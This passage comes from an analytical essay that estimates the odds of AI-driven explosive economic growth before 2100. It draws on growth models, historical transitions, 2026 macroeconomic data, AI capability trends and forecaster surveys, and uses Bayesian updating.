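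Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes more specific criticisms of the model. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines for all tasks in the same proportion, but companies would have strong reasons to concentrate on whatever was holding them back. It also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself, and it leaves out digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Adding these features would probably speed up growth in the model, though Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

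Jones responds to expectations of a sudden change by pointing out that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed the economy, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. As Conversable Economist puts the argument, all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing. Both sides accept that automating some tasks has modest effects, as the history of these inventions shows. But none of them could do every kind of work, so their history can't show what would happen if machines took over the rest.

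*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with the one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A very fast transition might not require machines to take over everything. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, people always do 3% of tasks. Their equations imply that output per person could still rise about 18-fold as machines perfected all the other tasks and people moved to the remaining 3%. If that took a century, growth would average about 3% a year, too little to be called a new phase. If it took 20 years, growth would average about 15% a year, well above the Metaculus essay's threshold, before slowing to the rate at which people themselves improve.

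## Would we see a transition coming, and are there signs of one in 2026?

Figures for total output would probably give only a few years' warning of a transition driven by a fast-growing new sector. In late 2026 American growth is strong but within its usual range, and world growth is ordinary. The share of American output that goes to workers is the lowest since records began in 1947, and measures of AI progress are moving much faster than anything in the national accounts.

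### How much warning did past transitions give?

Erdil argues in a Metaculus essay that past transitions became visible less than half an economic doubling time before they happened. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so we shouldn't expect to see signs of a transition until it is less than a decade away. Erdil concludes that the absence of signs today is only weak evidence about the chance of a transition in the next century.

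The rule comes from the speed of the two past transitions. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries, each much less than the previous doubling time. Three thousand years is a little over 1% of a foraging doubling, and 300 years is a third of a farming doubling. With a doubling time of 23 years, these fractions give warning times of about four months and eight years. So even if the rule is sound, the two cases leave the warning time uncertain by a factor of about 25.

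Britain's industrial transition is the only one we can use as a test, because nobody recorded the start of farming. Bouscasse and colleagues infer English productivity from wages and population. Plagues and recoveries changed both, but by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. After that, wages were higher than their earlier relationship with population would predict, so productivity must have risen. They estimate that it grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

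If we date the arrival of industrial growth to about 1830, the first sign came some 230 years earlier. That is a quarter of the 900 years the world economy took to double in the farming era, as Erdil's rule would suggest. But the rule works for Britain only if we measure the warning against this much slower world average. British output was already doubling about every 116 years, so the warning lasted two doublings of Britain's own economy. Two doublings of today's world economy would take 46 years.

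Nobody at the time could have used this warning. At 2% a decade, productivity rises by about 10% in fifty years, which is tiny compared with the effects of a plague that halves the population. Wages didn't reveal the change either, because rapid population growth held them down through the eighteenth century. Economists still disagree about the evidence. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

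Total output would have been only slightly more revealing. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British output grew by 0.69% a year from 1700 to 1760 and 1.32% from 1780 to 1801. Nearly all of that increase came from faster population growth, since output per person grew by 0.31% a year in the first period and 0.35% in the second. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry finds that output per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, up from 0.13% over the previous six centuries. He argues that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank.

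The make-up of the economy changed before its growth rate did. The share of English workers in agriculture was stable in the sixteenth century but began a long decline around 1600. Cotton and iron production later grew very quickly, but these industries were too small to affect national output much until the mid-nineteenth century. An observer in 1790 would have learned more from cotton mills than from national output, but would have found it hard to know that cotton mattered more than other growing trades.

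### How a small sector overtakes a large one

Simple arithmetic shows why total output reveals a change so late. Suppose that an automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, then after t years it is

99 × 1.03^t + 1 × 2^t

Growth in any year is 3% plus 97 percentage points multiplied by the automated sector's share at the start of that year.

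| Year | Growth of total output | Automated sector's share at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| 6 | 24.1% | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 51.2% |
| 8 | 52.7% | 67.1% |

In the first two years, growth is high but not unusual, since the world economy grew about as fast during the boom after the Second World War. Growth would first look strange in the third year. By the seventh year, growth is explosive and the automated sector is larger than the rest of the economy.

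The sector could have been growing long before the first row. At the same speed, it would have taken about 14 years to go from a millionth of the economy to 1%. Throughout that time it would have added less than one percentage point to total growth. As Hanson pointed out, a new way of growing may exist on a small scale well before it noticeably affects total growth.

The warning time depends on how fast the new sector grows, not on the doubling time of the old economy. In the example, growth rises from 6% to 30% in about four years. If the automated sector doubled every two years instead, the same rise would take about ten years. Erdil's figure of a decade is therefore reasonable for a fairly slow transition but too long for a fast one.

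Hanson's own forecast implies even less warning. In his simulated transition, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value in the first year in which anyone could notice it. An increase from 3% to about 3.2%, for example, would be statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary good year. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth, and to grow perhaps a millionfold in the two years after that.

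We could get an earlier warning by watching individual sectors, but most such warnings would be false. Hanson notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, and almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. In his 2000 paper, he mentions a recent rise in American growth that some people were calling a new industrial revolution. The rise didn't last, and from 2007 to 2019 productivity growth was below its long-run average.

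The example assumes that the automated sector can keep doubling however large it becomes, and that people value its output as much as before. If some essential tasks still need people, the sector's share of the economy will grow more slowly than the table shows.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to look for earlier signs. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computers and AI were about to make growth rise rapidly. If machines were becoming able to replace workers, several things should change before growth itself became extreme:

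- Machines should become easier to substitute for workers.
- Productivity growth should rise.
- Owners of capital should receive a growing share of income.
- The amount of capital per unit of output should rise, perhaps at an increasing rate.
- Computers and software should become a larger share of capital.
- Productivity gains that official statistics miss should grow.

Most of these tests failed in 2021. Those that passed implied that the acceleration was a century or more away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

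Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revises the tests and applies them to newer data. It keeps the tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital. It drops the test for capital per unit of output, because very productive machines could make this ratio fall instead of rise, and the other two tests, because they are too hard to measure regularly. It adds indicators such as interest rates, which should rise if people save less because they expect to be much richer soon.

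In July 2026, two of the tracker's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Interest rates; computing equipment as a share of equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
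| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then asks how unusual recent values would be if the trend had stopped in 2010. So an indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise as it did before. The lab says both indicators with strong ratings are continuing their historical upward trends.

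An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it is in the top fifth of the range the lab simulates. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to be that high by chance, but six are. The excess is notable, but several of the indicators measure nearly the same thing, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

The most direct test of an AI-driven transition gives a neutral result. The lab traces each dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If that share were 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labour, a loop that could make growth explode. The share is flat or falling slightly. Trammell, who works on the project, writes in another version from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that there is still little sign of rapid automation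 in macroeconomic data.

### American growth in 2026

The latest growth figures are higher than those the tracker used in July. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) first put American growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%. A month later, the bureau raised this to 4.3%, nearly twice the previous quarter's rate (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). These rates are annualised, meaning they show how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Output rose by a little over 1% during the quarter itself.

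| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US output growth, third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
| US productivity growth over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| US productivity growth since the end of 2019 | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Share of US output going to workers | 52.7% | lowest since 1947 |
| World output growth, forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 3.7% average from 2000 to 2019 |

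Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the long-run average for output, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the productivity and labour figures. Productivity here means output per hour in non-farm businesses. The world forecast comes from the International Monetary Fund.

American and world growth are both still within the range of the industrial era. American growth was faster than 4.3% as recently as 2023, and quarterly rates vary widely, from 0.1% to 4% in 2025 alone. The latest figure may also change again, since EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) gives 23 December as the date of the next estimate. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is almost as large as the effect of the automated sector in the first year of the example, so one quarter's figures could easily hide such a sector or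 falsely suggest one.

Productivity is a better measure of automation's effects, because it should rise when machines replace people. It grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, as output rose without an increase in hours worked. Over the year it grew by 2.4%, close to the average since 1947. Productivity has grown clearly faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before, but that rate is only normal by longer standards. Some of the improvement came before AI systems like ChatGPT existed.

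The strongest productivity figure is for companies outside finance, whose output per hour rose 5.0% in a year. Growth that fast would be remarkable if it continued for several years and spread to other businesses, but so far it has lasted one year, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period.

Of these figures, only the labour share is outside its earlier range, at a record low. Nordhaus's test would lead us to expect this, since capital's share should rise as machines replace workers. But the series covers only 79 years, less than half of the industrial era, and capital's share began rising well before modern AI. A sharp fall in the labour share over a few years would be much better evidence of a transition than a new low at the end of a long decline.

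### Building AI and using it

AI can raise measured output in two ways. Companies can spend money building it, which counts as output just as building factories or railways does. People can also use it to produce more than they could before. Only the second way could keep growth high after the construction boom ends.

Much of the recent strength in the American economy comes from investment. According to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), the first estimate for the third quarter showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at an annualised 37.4%, and software investment at 9.6%. House building fell by 3.3% as data centres took resources away from it. In the revised figures, business investment as a whole grew by 16.1%, according to the Chinese financial report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026).

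This spending adds less to American output than it seems to, because many of the chips and servers come from abroad. If a company buys $100 million of chips made in Taiwan, American investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output, so the purchase adds nothing to the total. In the third quarter, trade subtracted 3.21 percentage points from growth, and imports accounted for about 2.6 of those points. The import figure covers all imports, not only AI equipment.

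The chips do count towards GWP because they are part of Taiwan's output, so world growth is a better measure of the building boom than American growth. World growth remains slightly below its average for the first two decades of the century.

The gains from using AI are harder to measure. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that they began to arrive in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. The argument relies on a "J-curve", in which measured productivity suffers at first and improves later. This happens because companies adopting a major technology first spend time and money on retraining and reorganisation, which produces little that statisticians can count.

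The J-curve is a sensible explanation for a delay, but it is hard to test over short periods because it can explain both weak productivity growth, while companies are still preparing, and strong growth, once the benefits arrive. Growth well above the 2.2% average for several years would support the theory, especially if it were fastest in the industries that use AI most. The current rate of 2.4% is too close to the average to be much evidence either way.

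These data can't rule out an early transition either. A sector that doubled every year and made up 0.5% of the economy would add only about half a percentage point to growth. An effect that small could be present in the 2026 figures without anyone being able to detect it.

### Faster-moving measures of AI progress

Measures of AI itself are changing far more quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

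A second sign comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published data that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and error would suggest a slowdown. This is a change in the rate of progress, whereas most economic indicators continue old trends. But the acceleration covers less than a year at one company.

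AI is also doing more of the work of AI research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If research needs all of these tasks, it can't speed up much until the agents improve at the ones they do worst.

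Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). AI could be making an important contribution without yet raising the overall rate of progress, for example if it is offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

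Erdil suggests looking for a part of the economy that is growing fast and has a plausible way to keep doing so until it dominates the rest. AI clearly meets the first condition, and automated research could let it meet the second. But none of these measures is in units of economic output. A model that succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time may save a company a lot of labour or very little, depending on how much work the results take to check and whether the rest of the job still needs a person. No past transition shows how a tenfold increase in task length translates into economic growth, so we can use the measures as an early warning that AI is changing quickly, but not to predict when the economy will change.

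## How do these estimates change the odds of transformative AI before 2100?

Erdil's 20% chance that the industrial phase ends by 2100 implies about a 13% chance of transformative AI by then, or 4% to 10% if we allow that growth might fade instead. These figures are based on very little evidence about AI. Progress in AI since 2022 could reasonably raise them to between 20% and 50%, but raising them to 90% would take much stronger evidence.

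### From the end of a phase to transformative AI

The calculation multiplies three probabilities:

P(transformative AI by 2100) = P(phase ends by 2100) × P(growth speeds up, if it ends) × P(AI is the cause, if growth speeds up)

In a 2022 Metaculus essay, Erdil put the last of these at 65%. Erdil could not think of a plausible way for any other technology on the horizon to start a new growth phase, and saw AI research as the only fast-growing activity that might keep growing fast until it dominated the economy. Erdil went no higher because the cause could be something nobody can yet see. Industry, for example, was not growing unusually fast in 1400.

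The essay assumes that the phase can end only in faster growth, so the middle probability is 1:

0.20 × 1 × 0.65 = 0.13

Both past phases ended in faster growth, but two cases are too few to be certain that the next one will. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this by adding one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, which gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, that the next phase will also end in faster growth.

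Davidson is more open to a slowdown. He gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so, and at least a 10% chance that AI will cause explosive growth this century. If we treat these minimums as exact and assume the industrial era ends in one of these two ways, the chance that it ends in an acceleration is 10 in 35, or 29%.

| Chance that growth speeds up if the phase ends | Basis | Transformative AI by 2100 |
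|---|---|---|
| 100% | Erdil's essay | 13% |
| 75% | Laplace's rule | 10% |
| 50% | Even split | 6.5% |
| 29% | Davidson's minimums | 4% |

A good argument supports the top row. Erdil's formula uses the rate at which past phases gave way to faster ones, so the 20% may already be the chance of an acceleration rather than of any kind of ending. A fade would then lower the estimate only by leaving fewer doublings before 2100. On the two slowest growth paths considered earlier, the formula gives an 8% to 9% chance of a transition, and therefore a 5% to 6% chance of one caused by AI. Multiplying those figures by 75% or 50% as well would count the same slowdown twice.

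### If something else starts the transition

The 13% leaves out cases in which something other than AI speeds up growth, which account for another seven percentage points. Erdil thought human-level AI would soon follow in those cases too. Growth ten times faster would also speed up progress in computing.

Most transitions with causes other than AI count toward these odds if "transformative AI" refers only to what AI can do, but none count if AI has to cause the transition. Erdil's formula gives an 18% chance of a transition by 2090. If AI arrives within ten years of any transition, other causes would therefore add about six points to the odds of transformative AI before 2100, bringing the total to 19%. AI with the same abilities might also arrive without any change in growth, but we can't estimate how likely that is from the lengths of past phases.

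Brain emulation, Hanson's candidate for the next phase, falls between the two. Counting emulations as AI would raise the figure to somewhat above 65%.

### How much evidence would it take?

To update the 13% on evidence about AI, we convert it from a probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), then multiply the odds by a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

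Erdil considered a transition within two doublings. The phase model gives this a 14% chance, or odds of about 1 to 6, so it would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 to make the transition as likely as not. In 2022, Erdil judged that the evidence was far weaker than that.

Erdil did agree with more optimistic forecasters that the AI of 2022 looked like what one would expect to see two to five doublings before a transition. But this doesn't make two to five doublings the most probable wait. A brain tumour can be expected to cause persistent headaches, yet most people with headaches don't have a tumour, because tumours are rare. Erdil thought that forecasters such as Cotra had made this mistake by ignoring how rare transitions are.

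The table shows what different Bayes factors do to several starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | Factor of 3 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11% | 20% | 45% | 81% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 69% | 92% |
| 13% | 31% | 47% | 75% | 94% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% | 83% | 96% |

The starting probability matters a great deal with a factor of 6, but with a factor of 100, people who start at 4% and people who start at 20% both end up thinking transformative AI is likely.

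Predicting transformative AI by an earlier date requires stronger evidence, because the phase model assigns a lower probability to a transition by then. The next table assumes 3% growth and a 65% chance that AI causes any transition.

| AI causes a transition by the end of | Probability from phase lengths | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 2040 | 2.8% | 34 |
| 2050 | 4.8% | 20 |
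| 2075 | 9% | 10 |
| 2100 | 13% | 7 |

### What might the evidence since 2022 justify?

The size of a Bayes factor depends mostly on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. If that probability is 17%, the factor can't be above 6, and a factor of 100 requires a probability of at most 1%. So we need to estimate how likely AI as good as today's would be in a century without transformative AI.

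Recent AI progress was faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

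But surprising progress is strong evidence for transformative AI only if it would have been even less likely without transformative AI on the way. Progress has been especially fast in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The same progress could occur even if AI masters checkable work but takes a century to learn to run a company or repair a boiler.

The economic evidence doesn't settle whether transformative AI will arrive before 2100. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on output and employment, and that most forecasters did not expect them by now. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence against transformative AI. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. This revenue shows that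 customers find AI useful, but it is still less than 0.1% of world output.

To illustrate the judgement with invented numbers, suppose that AI as capable as today's had a 60% chance of appearing by 2026 if AI was going to cause a transition by 2050, and a 20% chance if the transition was going to come between 2050 and 2100. The phase model gives these two cases probabilities of 4.8% and 8.4%. The updated probabilities then depend on how likely such AI was to appear by 2026 if neither case is true.

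| Chance of AI this good by 2026 without transformative AI by 2100 | Bayes factor | Transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 3.5 | 34% |
| 5% | about 7 | 51% |
| 2% | about 17 | 72% |

Nobody can measure the figures in the first column. A value between 5% and 10% seems reasonable, because a world without transformative AI could still have software that is excellent at some kinds of mental work. A factor of 100 is much harder to defend, because in this example it would require a figure of about 0.3%. The figure would have to be that low because even a world heading for transformative AI in the 2080s would probably not have AI this good in 2026.

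It is also unclear how close current measures are to the abilities that matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They previously based this forecast on the length of the tasks AI can complete, but they don't know what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and their expected dates have moved slightly earlier.

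### Counting the same evidence twice

The 13% already includes some evidence about AI, because Erdil chose 65% partly on the basis of how fast AI research was growing. Someone who updates the 13% on that growth counts some of the same evidence twice.

One way to avoid this is to choose the figure as if AI were one of several possible causes. If its share were 20% instead of 65%, the starting probability would be 4%, and a factor of 7 would raise it to about 23%. But the factor should be larger with this lower starting point, because AI's progress before 2022 would then also count as new evidence. The right answer is therefore probably between 23% and the 51% from the example.

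Measures of AI progress also overlap. Suppose that test scores, task lengths and revenue each had a Bayes factor of 3. If they were independent, their combined factor would be 27, enough to raise a probability of 13% to 80%. But all three rise when the underlying models improve, so someone who had seen the test scores could have predicted much of the rest. A combined factor of 4 or 5 would be more sensible, which would raise the probability to about 40%.

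Similarly, experts have read about the same test scores and revenue, so anyone who has already updated on this news would count it twice by treating an expert's higher estimate as separate evidence.

### How Erdil's own forecast has changed

Erdil now expects automation much sooner than the essay suggested. According to the essay, transformative AI was difficult to imagine before world output doubled at least once more, which at 3% growth would have taken until about 2045. Around 2025, Erdil's median date for American growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil also expected AI to need about 30 more years to do everything remote workers do.

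By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to the podcast's host in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If full automation led directly to a new growth phase, a 50% chance of one by 2040 would require a Bayes factor of about 34 relative to the essay's model. Erdil has not given a Bayes factor himself, and full automation might not speed up growth immediately, but the comparison shows how far his forecast is from one based on phase lengths.

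In that discussion, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought it more likely than not. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers working with a fixed supply of computers could keep finding large improvements, each making the next easier. Erdil thinks the evidence that they could is still thin.

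Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes an even quicker change of mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After three months of watching progress in mathematics and other checkable work, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The evidence may justify such a large revision, but when forecasts change this fast, it makes sense to keep a slower-moving estimate alongside them.

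### How do other published estimates compare?

Davidson produced two of the best-known estimates. He estimated about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100 in a report that drew analogies with how long past technologies took to develop. Erdil's estimate is also 20%, but the match is a coincidence because his figure is the chance of a change in growth from any cause.

In 2021, Davidson made a later estimate, this time of the odds of explosive growth driven by AI. He gave a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough to bring growth to 30% by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would then produce explosive growth. Multiplying these gives at least 10%. In a draft report that drew on estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 much higher, at about 80%.

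Recent surveys are more optimistic about what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel whether most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

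The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture. That is over ten times the 2.8% chance, estimated from phase lengths, that AI will cause a transition by then. But the panel was rating AI's effect on society in general, and a technology could rank that high without making the economy grow ten times faster.

Economists expect much smaller effects on growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The economists put the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 at 14%. In that scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

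Even if this happened, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% otherwise, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study (2026). The economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, leaving roughly a one-in-ten chance of anything higher. They pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres are slow to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

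These reasons to expect a delay are sensible, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after machines arrive that can do nearly all industrial work and build more such machines. In those conditions, growth models produce growth of only 3.5% if some essential work still depends on people or something else scarce. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

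The forecasting site Metaculus has several relevant questions, but their answers are inconsistent. In October 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was 2055. The question requires world output to be 30% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Yet in August 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* gave a median of 11.3% for the fastest year of growth this century, and less than a 25% chance of reaching 30%. The questions had 114 and 52 forecasters, and neither group will learn the answer for a long time, so these figures deserve little weight.

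The table lists the main estimates. Those from 2023 or earlier are now mostly of historical interest because they predate most of the progress described above.

| Source | Date | What it estimates | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (first report) | by 2021, historical | Human-level AI by 2100 | about 20% | Analogies with past technologies |
| Cotra | by 2021, historical | AI that raises growth to 20–30%, by 2100 | about 80% | Computing power needed to match the brain |
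| Davidson (second report) | 2021, historical | Explosive growth driven by AI by 2100 | at least 10% | Growth theory and AI forecasts |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023, historical | Explosive growth this century | about even | Growth models and judgement |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Transformative AI | median 2042 | Public forecasts |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | First year of 30% world growth | median 2055 | Public forecasts |
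| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14% | Survey of economists |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that general AI exists before 2100 | 80% | Survey of AI experts |
| Metaculus | August 2026 | World growth of 30% in any year this century | under 25% | Public forecasts |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 | Personal judgement |

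Much of the spread comes from definitions, since some estimates are for AI capability and others are for economic growth. Davidson's one-in-three chance that human-level AI leads to explosive growth links the two. Multiplying it by the expert panel's 80% gives a 27% chance of explosive growth. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gives a 58% chance of 30% growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. Using that figure instead gives 46%.

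These products are rough, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work and some of the growth could come after 2100, but they are a useful check on the phase calculation. Moving from 13% to 27% takes a Bayes factor of about 2.5, and moving from 13% to 46% takes nearly 6. Someone who accepts both the phase model and one of these products must therefore think the evidence about AI is at least moderately strong.

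### Does steady growth create a heavy burden of proof?

Some people would reject all these updates on the grounds that growth has been steady for generations. They argue that transformative AI would break that pattern, so anyone who predicts it this century needs extraordinary evidence.

Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, disagrees. Growth has become far faster over history, whether continuously or in jumps from one phase to the next, so a further increase would have precedents.

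Davidson reaches a similar view through what he calls the "ignorance story". The past 150 years suggest that growth will stay near its present rate, while the past 10,000 years suggest that it will speed up. Someone who doesn't know why growth sped up in the past should neither rule out another acceleration by 2100 nor confidently expect one. He gives the recent trend more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the long-run trend more weight for distant dates.

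Economists who forecast growth to 2100 have been more confident that the recent trend will continue. In the survey Davidson cites, the average forecast for growth in income per person was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. Growth could also average less than 5% even if it became explosive late in the century. For example, 72 years of 2% growth followed by eight years of 30% growth average 4.5%.

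The best case against Karnofsky is that past accelerations show that growth can speed up, but not that it is likely to do so in any particular century. The phase account includes only two accelerations in about two million years. If we measure phases in years, the chance of another by 2100 is about 0.007%, and reaching even odds would take a Bayes factor of about 14,000. The burden of proof is light only if we measure phases in doublings or if growth depends on the size of the economy. Jones also points out that American income per person stayed on trend through several major inventions, which counts against expecting a break.

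This is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify demanding extraordinary evidence. Measuring in years fits the three phases badly, and the steadiness of recent growth is weaker evidence for permanent growth than it seems. If phases end at a constant rate per doubling, the foraging and farming phases imply a 39% chance that the industrial phase would last at least 10 doublings. If steady growth is permanent, that chance is 100%. The industrial record therefore favours permanent growth by a factor of only 2.6.

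Suppose someone began with even odds between permanent steady growth and the phase model. After seeing the industrial record, they would give steady growth a 72% chance and the phase model 28%. Their estimate for transformative AI by 2100 would be 28% of 13%, or just under 4%. To raise that to even odds, they would need evidence that favored transformative AI by a factor of about 26, which is substantial and about four times the factor needed in Erdil's model. They would need a factor of 1,000 only if they were more than 99% sure that no faster phase is coming.
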